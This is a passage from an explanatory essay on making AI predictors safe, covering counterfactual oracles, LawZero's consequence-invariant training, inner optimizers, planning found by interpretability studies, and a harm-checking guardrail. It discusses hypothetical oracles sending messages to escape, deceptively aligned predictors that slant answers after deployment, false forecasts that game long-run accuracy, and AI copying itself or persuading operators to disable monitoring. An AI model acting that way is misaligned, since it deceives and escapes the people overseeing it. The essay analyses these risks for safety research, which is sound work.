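where *I*ᴇ is 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke build *S* from any strictly convex function *g*, a curve that bends upward everywhere, by setting *S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*). With *g*(*o*) = *o*², this equals *F*² − (*F* − *o*)². The oracle cannot change *F*², because nobody will read its answer in the cases that count, so all it can do is reduce the squared error. If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, its best answer is 6.

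The oracle now gets no reward for escaping. A message can free it only if someone reads the message, and by then the oracle has received its 0 and the episode has ended. In the erased cases, the same message is scored as a forecast of *F*, and probably a very bad one. The oracle can therefore increase its reward only by forecasting accurately. The newspaper's bank is also safer, because the oracle can't gain reward by starting a run when no depositor sees the forecasts for which it is rewarded.

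The argument depends on the reward, not the answer's content, so the oracle can write as much as people want. Armstrong and O'Rourke let it answer many questions in one episode and reward it with the sum of the separate scores whenever the device erases the whole set of answers. They also give a reward that makes the oracle name the most likely value of a quantity and state its probability correctly.

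The operators must ensure that the oracle cannot influence the random device. The oracle also shouldn't be able to predict the device, since if it could predict that people would read a certain answer, it would have no incentive to make that answer accurate. The automatic system must resist manipulation, because it alone reads the erased answers.

The question must also have an answer the automatic system can find out. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is "Will this medical treatment work?" If the device erases the oracle's prediction, somebody still has to test the treatment without knowing the prediction. People also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could predict this, and would then forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. Two such oracles could again make each other's forecasts come true.

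Erasure also slows learning, because the oracle learns only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle learns from only a hundred answers for every ten thousand questions. Erasing answers more often would speed up learning but would deprive people of more answers, including some they urgently need.

This argument identifies the best policy for a system whose only objective is this reward. It does not show that training produces such a system rather than an inner optimizer with some other objective.

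### The experiment with 26 companies

The counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, which can differ from what happens when people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this difference using 26 fictional companies and a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The network took a company as input and forecast that company's profit.

If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and each company earned 70 percent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the oracle publicly forecast 6.

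During training, the error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but the error on public forecasts did not. More training could not have helped, because the network had already learned the forecasts that maximized its reward. Under the experiment's rules, even a perfectly trained oracle would underestimate every company's public profit by 30 percent of the undisturbed figure, except for the company that earns nothing. If people asked about each company equally often, the mean squared error would be about 19, which corresponds to a typical miss of a little over 4 on profits between 0 and 25.

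An analyst who knew the rule could read the forecast of 6 and privately expect 7.8. But publishing 7.8 would raise the profit to 8.88, making the corrected forecast wrong too. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is 10.5, the solution of *f* = 4.2 + 0.6*f*. If engineers retrained a predictor on the results of its own public forecasts, those forecasts would climb toward 10.5, from 6 to 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on.

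It isn't obvious that 10.5 is the better answer. It is accurate, but more than 40 percent of it exists only because the oracle predicted it. An investor who wants to know how good the company is might prefer the 6. But a tax office planning next year's budget needs the figure that will appear in the accounts, so the counterfactual oracle gives it the wrong number without indicating how large the error is.

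The world in which nobody reads the forecast may also differ from ordinary life because erasing a forecast can have effects of its own. Suppose a central bank publishes the oracle's forecast every month, and one month the device erases it. The missing forecast might alarm people. The oracle is rewarded for predicting what happens after an erasure, including any such alarm, so its forecast doesn't necessarily describe a world in which nobody asked the question.

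### Learning from a fixed record

LawZero's predictor needs no erasure device because its training doesn't depend on what happens after it answers. Bengio and colleagues train it toward a *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from updating initial beliefs on a body of evidence.

Suppose there are two theories of a disease, with initial probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the medical records are ten times as likely under the second theory. Multiplying each probability by its relative likelihood gives weights of 0.8 and 2, so the second theory now has a probability of 2/2.8, or about 0.71. If the first theory gives a patient a 30 percent chance of recovery and the second gives 60 percent, the posterior forecast is their weighted average, about 51 percent. The calculation does not include what the patient or the doctor will do after hearing the forecast.

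The predictor uses the same method on a vast scale. Its initial beliefs, the *prior* *P*₀, cover every causal theory that people can express in language, mathematics or code, and the prior gives more weight to theories with shorter descriptions. The evidence is a fixed dataset *D*ₙ that records who claimed what, so the predictor need not take every claim as true. The target is *P*ₙ = *P*₀(· | *D*ₙ). Nobody can compute this exactly, so a neural network *Q* approximates it. The training objective is zero when *Q* equals *P*ₙ and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call *P*ₙ honest because the prior and the data alone determine its answers. Those answers can still be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is poor.

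Informally, consequence-invariant training requires that the objective, the procedure that adjusts the network, and the choice between saved versions of it never reward, penalize or rank a predictor because of what its deployed answers cause. This applies to predicted and desired consequences as well as actual ones.

Training on user ratings clearly breaks the rule. A less obvious breach, which would look like ordinary quality control, would be to publish forecasts from several versions of the predictor for a month and continue with the most accurate one. If the forecasts were about banks, this procedure would favor a version whose predictions of failure caused runs and so came true, even if nothing in the training code referred to consequences.

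The rule does allow training on questions *about* consequences. A predictor may incur a loss for misjudging whether an announcement would start a run, but never for starting one. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping these two kinds of loss apart by splitting the objective into two parts. One part fits explanations to the existing records. The other works out what those explanations imply for the future, and the software blocks its errors from changing the explanations. They haven't yet analyzed whether this split also satisfies their formal definition.

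Events after deployment can enter the dataset for a later training run as ordinary records. No single run then rewards influence, but a series of runs could resemble the retraining that Perdomo and colleagues studied, in which a forecast shifts to whatever level makes it come true. Including the forecast in the records as a cause can protect against this. A predictor given the company's profit of 7.8 and the earlier announcement of 6 can attribute the extra 1.8 to the announcement, whereas one given only the profits will infer that the company has improved.

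### Exchanging futures that the prior cannot tell apart

The informal rule is about training code, and Bengio and colleagues wanted a mathematical property to go with it. They propose that a disinterested system should treat two possible futures alike if only a preference could distinguish them.

Take tomorrow's toss of a fair coin. Every possible world in which the coin lands heads has a counterpart in which it lands tails. Let σ be the operation that exchanges them. More generally, σ may be any reversible rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. If *y* is a statement, σ*y* is the statement that describes the same worlds after the exchange, so that "heads" becomes "tails". A predictor is *consequence-invariant* if, for every such σ and every question it can answer,

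*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

For the coin, this requires equal probabilities for heads and tails. The posterior *P*ₙ always has the property because it equals *P*₀(*y* and *x* and *D*ₙ) / *P*₀(*x* and *D*ₙ), and σ changes neither of these prior probabilities. It preserves the prior and leaves the data, which lie in the past, unchanged.

A partly trained network won't have the property, because it starts from random weights and its errors are asymmetric. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose the requirement on the training process. The objective *J* must give a predictor *Q* and its exchanged version σ*Q* the same score, *J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*), and each training step must be exactly as likely after the exchange as before it.

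Invariance rules out a reward for consequences. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but deploying one tends to bring about event *A* and deploying the other *B*, where *A* and *B* are interchangeable under the prior. If the objective scored the first predictor higher because its designers liked *A*, exchanging *A* and *B* would reverse the ranking. An invariant objective gives the same scores before and after the exchange, so it can't include a preference for *A* over *B*.

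Most events people care about have no such twin. A bank run and a quiet day at the bank differ in probability and in many of their effects, and an allowed σ can't just swap their labels, because it has to preserve all the connections between events. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection grows with the number of exchanges that map an event to a distinct alternative the predictor's language can also express. They call this a critical caveat but don't analyze it. They also describe the formal requirement as hard to test from a system's behavior and leave its exact relation to the informal rule for future work. In the bank example, then, the protection depends mostly on the informal rule.

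### What the symmetry forbids and what it allows

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a point that starts at 0 on a line and moves one step left or right at each moment. The predictor announces the probability that the next step will be to the right, and the announcement becomes the actual probability, as long as it lies between 25 and 75 percent. (The inequality printed in the paper has the opposite effect, but the claim that all these forecasts are fixed points only holds on this reading.)

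Within this range, any probability the predictor announces becomes the true one, so it could steer the point without losing accuracy. To bring the point to position 10, it would announce 75 percent whenever the point was to the left of 10 and 25 percent whenever it was to the right. The point would reach 10 after about 20 steps on average and then stay near it. Anyone who checked the forecasts against the results would find them perfectly calibrated.

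The relevant σ is a mirror that exchanges left and right. It turns the position *z* into −*z* and a forecast of 70 percent into one of 30 percent. The prior treats the two directions alike, so the exchange is allowed, and a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

*Q*(right | *z*) = 1 − *Q*(right | −*z*)

The forecasts at opposite positions must add up to 100 percent, and the forecast at 0 must be 50 percent.

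| Policy | Forecast of "right" at −5 | At 0 | At 5 | Does the symmetry allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Steer to 10 | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
| Steer to 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| Push away from 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | Yes |

The same reasoning excludes steering to any single target *g* other than 0. A predictor that pulls the point toward *g* on one side must pull it equally toward −*g* on the other, so it can't steer to *g* alone. But the predictor can steer the point to 0, because mirroring doesn't move 0.

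This exception could matter outside the example. Suppose the line is a price and 0 is today's level. A predictor that steered to 0 would hold the price almost still when it would otherwise have moved a lot. One might fear that a system built for accuracy would aim to keep things as they are, since a price that barely moves is easy to forecast. The symmetry does not prevent this. The informal rule gives a reason to think such a goal won't develop, because no part of the training rewards a predictor for making the world easier to predict, but it doesn't prove that the goal can't develop.

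More symmetry gives more protection. In a second version, the positions form a circle, and a random number shifts the starting point after deployment. Every position is then interchangeable with every other, so an invariant predictor can't steer to any of them.

The result also depends on the prior. The mirror is an allowed exchange only because Bengio and colleagues assume that all forecasts the predictor might publish are equally likely beforehand. If the prior instead gave probability 1 to a particular policy, such as steering to 10, a predictor that followed that policy would count as invariant. The definition detects departures from the prior, so someone has to make sure that the prior is neutral.

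### Choosing which forecast to publish

A predictor that accounts for its own influence seems to face a circularity, since its forecast depends on what will happen, which depends on its forecast. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by treating the published forecast as an *intervention*, an event caused by something outside the predictor. In causal modeling notation, *do*(*Q̃* = *q*) means that someone sets the published forecast *Q̃* to the value *q*.

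An intervention is different from an observation. Depositors who see a careful forecaster announce a 99 percent risk may reasonably infer that the forecaster has found something wrong in the bank's accounts, but they learn nothing about the accounts if they know that a technician typed in the number as a test. An intervention may therefore change the predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past.

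During training, the predictor is therefore asked only questions of the form "What would be the probability of a run if the published forecast were *q*?" Fornasiere and colleagues say each question includes an acknowledgment that the predictor might really have answered something else. For the newspaper's bank, the right answer is 0.1 if *q* is low and 0.99 if *q* is high. Each question has one correct answer, so the predictor has no choice between self-fulfilling forecasts to exploit, and no training signal reaches it through the published number.

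Someone still has to decide what to print in the newspaper. Bengio and colleagues give this job to the scaffold around the predictor. It looks for a value that satisfies

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, *do*(*Q̃*(*y* | *x*) = *q*))

which means that the predictor would still give the probability *q* after allowing for the publication of *q*. Here both 0.1 and 0.99 qualify. The scaffold must choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, and one permitted criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of a specified harm. If the designers have listed a bank run as a harm, the scaffold publishes 0.1.

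Sometimes no value qualifies. Chan mentions that a forecast of near-certain victory might keep a candidate's supporters at home. Suppose the candidate has a 40 percent chance of winning if the forecast is above 50 percent, because supporters stay home, and a 60 percent chance otherwise, because they turn out. Then every possible forecast is wrong. The scaffold can do no better than announce 50 percent, which is ten points too low.

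When there are several fixed points, Fornasiere and colleagues instead suggest choosing the least certain one. This rule is attractive because it ignores consequences altogether. For the newspaper's bank, it happens to give the safer answer, because 0.1 is less certain than 0.99. But if the fixed points were 0.01 and 0.5, it would select 0.5 and expose the bank to an even chance of collapse, because it doesn't take that risk into account.

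Choosing by predicted harm avoids that outcome but puts a goal back into the system, as Bengio and colleagues openly accept. The goal sits in a few lines of software that people wrote and can read, so it is much easier to inspect than a preference spread through a neural network. The people who write it also gain real power. For example, whoever writes the criterion for a widely read economic forecast may decide which of two possible economies the public gets.

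### Are forecasts for an unread world useful?

People ask for forecasts in order to act on them, so it seems perverse to ask an AI what would happen if nobody acted on its answer. The answer will be least accurate where the AI has the most influence. It may also be wrong about smaller things, since a world in which the system plays no part might use less electricity, and the system's engineers might work elsewhere.

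This objection has some force against the counterfactual oracle, as the 26 companies show, but how much depends on the question. Whether a molecule binds to a protein or an asteroid will hit the Earth doesn't depend on who reads the forecast, so the oracle loses nothing on those questions. Other forecasts are useful because people respond in ways that make them false. If an oracle predicts 100,000 cases of an infection and the public responds by staying at home, the final count may be 40,000. The forecast was wrong about what followed, but it was the right thing to tell a health minister who was deciding whether to act. The oracle falls short when people need to plan for what will happen after publication, as the tax office does.

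The objection is weaker against LawZero's design, which can give both kinds of forecast. Someone can ask the predictor what would happen if it published nothing, and what would happen if it published 6, 7.8 or 10.5. The difference between the answers shows how much the forecast influences the outcome, which neither a counterfactual oracle nor an ordinary forecaster would show.

In exchange, the design needs accurate answers to all these hypothetical questions, most of which concern announcements that nobody will ever make. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues propose deliberately creating small opportunities for forecasts to influence events and adding the results to the training data. Such experiments could teach a predictor how customers react to a profit forecast, but they are less likely to teach it how depositors react to a warning about their bank,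 because deliberately starting a bank run would be irresponsible. On questions like the bank warning, an honest predictor would have to report a wide range of possibilities, and the scaffold would have to choose between forecasts using only rough estimates of their effects.

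## Optimization that arises inside a predictor

LawZero's rule governs the training process and the signals that may reach the network. The safety argument is about the trained network, and a harmless training objective doesn't guarantee a harmless network.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) uses a bottle cap to explain the difference between being optimized and optimizing. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that keeps water in a bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Training likewise searches for network settings with a low loss. The resulting network may be only a bundle of rules of thumb, or it may be an *optimizer*, which searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer,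 also known as an inner optimizer.

Optimization could arise in a predictor in four ways. The network may search only to predict better. It may search in pursuit of some other goal that training happened to produce. It may aim for accuracy over the long run, and so gain from a world that is easier to predict. Or it may have no goal but faithfully predict the words of someone who has one.

### Why training might produce search

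A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that learns the game has no use for search. Chess has far too many positions for that. Hubinger and colleagues describe the trade-off with a toy model. Let *P* be the total optimization that training can do, and *N* the number of different situations the network will face, each needing its own strategy. Let *x* be the amount of searching the network does for itself in each situation, and *f*(*x*) what it costs training to build a network that can search that much. Training spreads whatever is left over across all *N* situations, so the optimization that goes into each one is

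(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is 10*x*. With 5 situations, the total is 200 − *x*, so the best network does no searching. With 20 situations, the total is 50 + *x*/2, so training does best by putting everything into building a searcher, which gives 100 in each situation, compared with 50 from rules of thumb alone.

Nobody knows the real *f*, but the model suggests that varied tasks favor search, and predicting text on every subject is one of the most varied tasks. Training also tends to favor networks with short descriptions, and a general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Learning about optimization also helps a network predict text, because the people who wrote its training text were planning and choosing as they wrote.

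Other considerations make it less likely that a predictor will learn to search. Training improves a network in small steps, and a partial search algorithm may be useless, so training might never reach a complete one. A network that has to answer quickly also has less time to search.

### Look-ahead in game-playing networks

The clearest evidence that prediction can produce search comes from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. The researchers removed the search program and kept the network, which processes a position once and assigns a probability to each legal move. Leela's developers had trained this network to predict the results of searches by an earlier version.

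The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. They then used *activation patching*, which is running the network on a puzzle while overwriting one piece of its internal activity with activity from a slightly different chess position. If the answer changes, the network was using that piece.

Each puzzle has a best first move, a reply by the opponent and a best follow-up. Overwriting one layer's activity for the square where the follow-up would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Overwriting the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination, reduced the log odds by only 0.55. A *probe*, a small model trained to read information out of the network's activity, identified the follow-up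 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent on a network with random settings.

Jenner and colleagues used hard puzzles, which they selected because look-ahead was likely, and did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. However, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), habits learned in training can override look-ahead when the network chooses a move.

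Reinforcement learning can produce planning too. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. Its designers gave it no planning program or explicit model of the game. Even so, the researchers could use probes on its internal activity to predict which way it would later push a box off each square. The plans they found this way grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and improved when the agent was made to wait five steps before moving.

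The researchers then edited the agent's plans in 200 specially built levels, altering its activity to represent a longer walking route than the one it normally took. When they made the change in the last layer, the agent took the longer route 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for random changes of similar size. Rerouting a box in the same way worked 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent for random changes.

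### Planning a rhyme

A language model produces one token at a time, but it can represent possible rhymes for a line of verse before it starts writing the line. Anthropic tested this on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Planning in Poems* (2025). After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic had broken the model's internal activity down into *features*, patterns that each correspond to a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

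Suppressing "rabbit" there changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit" instead. When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial chatbot, so this experiment can't show that prediction alone produces such planning. But next-token prediction rewards looking slightly ahead. One of the researchers gives an example in the discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. To answer "What do you call someone who studies the stars?", a model must choose between "A" and "An", and it can only choose well if it has already predicted "astronomer".

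Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this kind of choice in Qwen-3 models that had been further trained to follow instructions. They counted a model as planning only if its representation of a later word both caused it to produce that word and shaped the text before it. On prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. The models often chose a rhyme in advance when completing couplets, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

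A probe can also find information that a model never uses. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63 percent of the time, while the Qwen and Llama models almost never did, because they still relied on the last word of the first line. This result rests on only five pairs of prompts, but *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between smaller Gemma and Llama models. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model was more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

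Planning within a task is not evidence of goals about the world. The Sokoban agent plans routes for boxes because engineers rewarded it for solving levels. Claude's plan ended at the word "rabbit", and the experiments give no reason to think the model chose the word for its effect on a reader. These experiments do show that training can produce mechanisms nobody designed for choosing an output based on what comes later. The chess network acquired such a mechanism by being trained to predict.

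### A goal that training did not specify

An inner optimizer becomes dangerous if its objective differs from the one its designers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. The agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach the door or to reach something red. If someone then puts it in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may skillfully navigate to a red chair instead of the door.

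A predictor has less room for this kind of mistake. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that a goal other than prediction will usually make a network predict worse, so training will tend to remove it. The exception is *deceptive alignment*, in which a network predicts well as a means to another goal. Suppose a network wants to maximize the number of paperclips in the world and understands that training alters networks that predict badly. It then has a reason to predict as well as it can until training is over. Once a hospital or a finance ministry relies on its answers, it can start slanting those that affect how many paperclips exist.

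Consequence-invariant training never rewards such a network for making paperclips. But a deceptive network and an honest one that make the same predictions have the same loss, because the loss depends only on the predictions. Which one training finds then depends on which is easier to reach or simpler to describe.

### Accuracy over the long run

A predictor could also optimize for accuracy over too long a period. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system that makes each prediction as accurate as possible from one that maximizes its long-run accuracy. The second system might give a bad answer now to make later questions easier.

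Suppose a predictor forecasts every week whether a price will rise or fall, and each is equally likely. An honest forecast of 50 percent has a log loss of 0.69, which adds up to about 36 over a year. Suppose also that a false warning of a crash in the first week would lead the government to control the price, making each later week's movement 95 percent predictable. If the predictor announces a 99 percent chance of a fall in the first week when the real chance is still 50 percent, its expected loss that week is 2.3. Its expected loss in each of the other 51 weeks is then about 0.2, for a yearly total of about 12. Unlike a self-fulfilling forecast, the warning reduces the total loss even if it doesn't come true. A system that minimizes its loss over the year will therefore send the false warning, but one that minimizes each week's loss separately won't.

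Next-token prediction doesn't train a network to use this trick. The network always receives the real passage, whatever it predicted, so a bad guess can't make the next token easier to predict. The same is true of training on LawZero's fixed dataset. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalizes aiming for long-run accuracy instead of single-answer accuracy, because the two aims lead to the same behavior until deployment, when answers begin to affect later questions.

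Hubinger and colleagues rely on an argument from simplicity. Caring about the future is an extra feature that a network would have to acquire, and training on single predictions doesn't require it. They are less confident that this argument applies to very capable predictors, which have to manage their own computation and might come to treat the outside world as another resource for making predictions.

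### Predicting an author who has goals

A predictor with no goals can still produce goal-directed text. If a passage begins like a letter from a con artist, the most accurate continuation is a persuasive attempt to get the reader's money. A con artist chooses words for their effects, so the predictor has to reproduce those choices to predict the text accurately.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about predictions of other AI systems. Somebody who came across an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 would have assumed that people had played it, but by 2022 the likely players were computers. The more impressive the text that a user asks for, the more probable it is that its author would be an AI. They give an example from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. When it had written an article about the future of AI and had to complete the sentence "This article was written by", it added "an AI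 writer". (Further training after the prediction stage may have encouraged that answer.)

Suppose a user asks for a document, dated next year, that completely solves a problem on which people have made little progress. The predictor might put the chance that people will solve it by then at 1 in 10,000. It might put the chance that a hostile AI already exists and would publish a convincing fake at 1 in 1,000. Given that the document exists, the probability that the hostile AI wrote it is then about 91 percent, and the predictor will probably write what it expects such an AI to write. It doesn't have to be superintelligent to do harm this way, since even its best guess at a manipulative document could manipulate someone. (It might also infer that the AI it is predicting is itself.)

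Users can try to make it unlikely that the predicted text has a hostile AI as its author. For example, they could ask what researchers would write if a disaster had destroyed the world's chip factories, or train the predictor only on old text. But a disaster set in the future doesn't rule out a hostile AI that already exists and has faked the evidence for the disaster. Asking only for things that a person could plausibly have written is safer, though it gives up much of what people would want from a very capable oracle.

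### Recording who said what

LawZero responds by changing the data before training. A process called *contextualization* turns most sentences into records of who said them, so "The drug is safe" becomes "The manufacturer stated in its March brochure that the drug is safe". Bengio and colleagues reserve the plain form for direct measurements, computations that someone has run, proven statements and hypotheses whose truth the predictor has to estimate.

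Suppose half of all new drugs are safe, and manufacturers' brochures describe 99 percent of the safe ones and 90 percent of the unsafe ones as safe. An ordinary text predictor completing a brochure should give "safe" a probability of about 95 percent, since that is how often the word appears in brochures. A predictor that treats the brochure as a claim should give the drug only a 52 percent chance of being safe. The brochure is almost no evidence of safety, because manufacturers describe safe and unsafe drugs as safe at similar rates.

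The same change is meant to stop the predictor from adopting goals expressed in text. An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "I must not let them switch me off" learns to continue in the writer's voice. Contextualized data instead records that someone wrote the sentence, and the predictor's task is to explain why they wrote it. A user can then ask whether a statement is true without asking what someone would say.

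*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that training on human data brings back an AI that can play a malicious character. Contextualization answers this objection well for factual questions. But the predictor still has to model malicious people to explain what they say, and a user who asks what a particular con artist would write next will still get a con artist's letter.

The larger problem is that no working method for contextualization exists yet. Bengio and colleagues state requirements for one but say they don't provide a completed algorithm. Such an algorithm would have to decide, across an enormous body of text, which sentences report a measurement and which only claim to. If it classified a forged laboratory result as a measurement, the forgery would count as fact. The rule of treating ordinary sources as claims by default limits this risk but leaves fewer plain facts to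 learn from.

The predictor could also learn the wrong meaning for the plain form. If nearly all its data consists of claims, it might treat "the drug is safe" as meaning "a respected source would say that the drug is safe", and every answer would again be a prediction of what an author would say. Bengio and colleagues require the wider pattern of evidence to determine what such statements mean, but nobody can check whether it does until someone builds the system.

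### Is prediction the easiest goal to instill?

Hubinger and colleagues think prediction is the easiest problem of this kind they know of, because the goal is so simple. Any network that predicts well must already contain a detailed model of the world, and the goal of reporting what this model makes most likely adds very little to it. A goal like satisfying human preferences would add much more, since the network would also need to represent what people prefer.

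Suppose training favors a goal in proportion to 2⁻ᵏ, where *k* is the number of bits needed to describe the goal to a system that already understands the world. If human preferences take 100 bits and a stray goal takes 20, training favors the stray goal by a factor of 2⁸⁰. If prediction takes 21 bits, training favors the stray goal over prediction by a factor of only 2. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, but the example shows why a simple goal has a better chance against its rivals.

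A network that predicts old text gains little from understanding its own situation, and it would need that understanding to deceive anyone. Its training also doesn't require the long-term goals that deception would serve.

There is also a reasonable opposing argument, much of which comes from Hubinger and colleagues. A predictor also needs some account of how its data was produced, such as which websites the text came from and in which years. An honest predictor must have at least part of this account built in, whereas a deceptive one could work it out when needed, as a step toward its real goal, and so might be the simpler network.

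Predicting people also requires a model of long-term planning, and a small change to the network might lead it to use that model for its own planning. Hubinger and colleagues consider this especially likely if developers then train the predictor with rewards, as they do with chatbots. People also can't check a prediction about a world that never existed, which makes it easier for a deceptive network to give false answers undetected.

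If developers must build a very capable system with some goal, prediction looks like a safer choice than most. But calling it "easier than the alternatives" doesn't quantify the danger. LawZero's bound on dangerous predictors is meant to do that.

### Looking for a hidden objective

If training can't rule out a hidden objective, researchers could try to find one by examining the network. *Interpretability* is the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and it includes the probes and patching experiments described above.

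A hidden objective would be much harder to find than the rhyme planning in those experiments. The researchers knew which rhyme to look for and where in the text it would probably appear. Even so, probes found rhyme information at the line break in models that didn't use it. Anthropic found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, and couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned in the others or the tool had missed the planning. Someone looking for a hidden objective doesn't know what it is, and it might affect only a few answers out of millions.

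Interpretability tools are improving. Anthropic can now train a model to translate its internal activity into readable text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better version of a tool that lists the concepts a model is using partway through its work. Such a tool might show that a predictor was representing its readers' reactions while answering a question about a molecule, which would be a useful warning. On other questions, a predictor may represent reactions because the question concerns them, and a list with no suspicious concepts doesn't prove that the predictor has no objective.

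Two leading interpretability teams no longer have a complete explanation of neural networks as their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced the change at Google DeepMind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Turning internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors that use this method, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

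Lindsey also explains that the need for interpretability is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it. A predictor that returns only a probability has no written reasoning to read. For now, interpretability can find some hidden objectives, but failing to find one is weak evidence that a predictor has none.

### What this does to the two arguments

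| What arises in the predictor | Motivation-limited argument | Capability-limited argument |
|---|---|---|
| Search that only serves prediction | Still holds | Is harder to make, because the predictor is more competent |
| A goal that training did not specify | Fails | Must hold against a system that looks for ways around its limits |
| A preference for long-run accuracy | Fails wherever an answer can make later questions easier | Must cover false forecasts as well as escape |
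| A simulated author with goals | Fails for questions that call for such an author's words | Depends on the most capable author the predictor can imitate |

Simulated authors are the most awkward case for the motivation-limited argument, because whether its main premise is true can depend on the question. The predictor itself has no preferences about outcomes, but a simulated con artist chooses words for their harmful effects. Developers therefore have to defend the premise for each kind of question they allow. It is easier to defend for LawZero's factual questions than for open-ended requests for text.

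Restricting answers to a short permitted list still prevents a deceptive predictor or a simulated AI from sending a message that frees it. It offers little protection against the false price warning, because that warning is a single number that looks like any other forecast.

Simulation also makes it harder to test what a predictor can do. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it generated a statement that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the output at least appeared to be an attempt at a solution. An evaluator who had tried only the plain title would have measured the ability of the author the model was simulating, which may be well below the model's own.

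## The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor

Since inspecting a trained network can miss a hidden goal, Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their theorem classifies predictors by what would happen if people used them, regardless of their internal workings. A predictor counts as dangerous whether it causes harm through an inner optimizer or through ordinary mistakes that happen to add up to the same harm.

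Training is partly random because the network's weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order, so two runs of the same procedure produce different predictors. The theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that a run has produced a dangerous predictor by any chosen step, including steps long before training ends.

### When the guardrail withholds an answer

The designers first name a harmful event, H, in ordinary language, such as the system copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to turn off monitoring. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm good enough to withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They can use a rougher one because training never rewards the predictor for avoiding H. The definition matters only for the guardrail and the safety analysis.

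The *guardrail* is a check that withholds an answer when the predicted risk of harm is too high. Before the system releases an answer, software asks the predictor how probable H would be if the system released it, and how probable H would be if the system stayed silent. The software compares the two in *log-odds*, which for a probability *p* means ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It withholds the answer if

(log-odds of H after release) − (log-odds of H after silence) ≥ α

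If the predictor gives H a probability of 1 in 1,000 after silence and 2 in 1,000 after release, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 withholds the answer. It would also do so if the risk doubled from one in a million, an increase too small to trigger a rule based on subtracting the probabilities.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would make at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the procedure would work and a 30 percent chance that giving this answer would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 percent, answering would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7, and the user would get no prediction.

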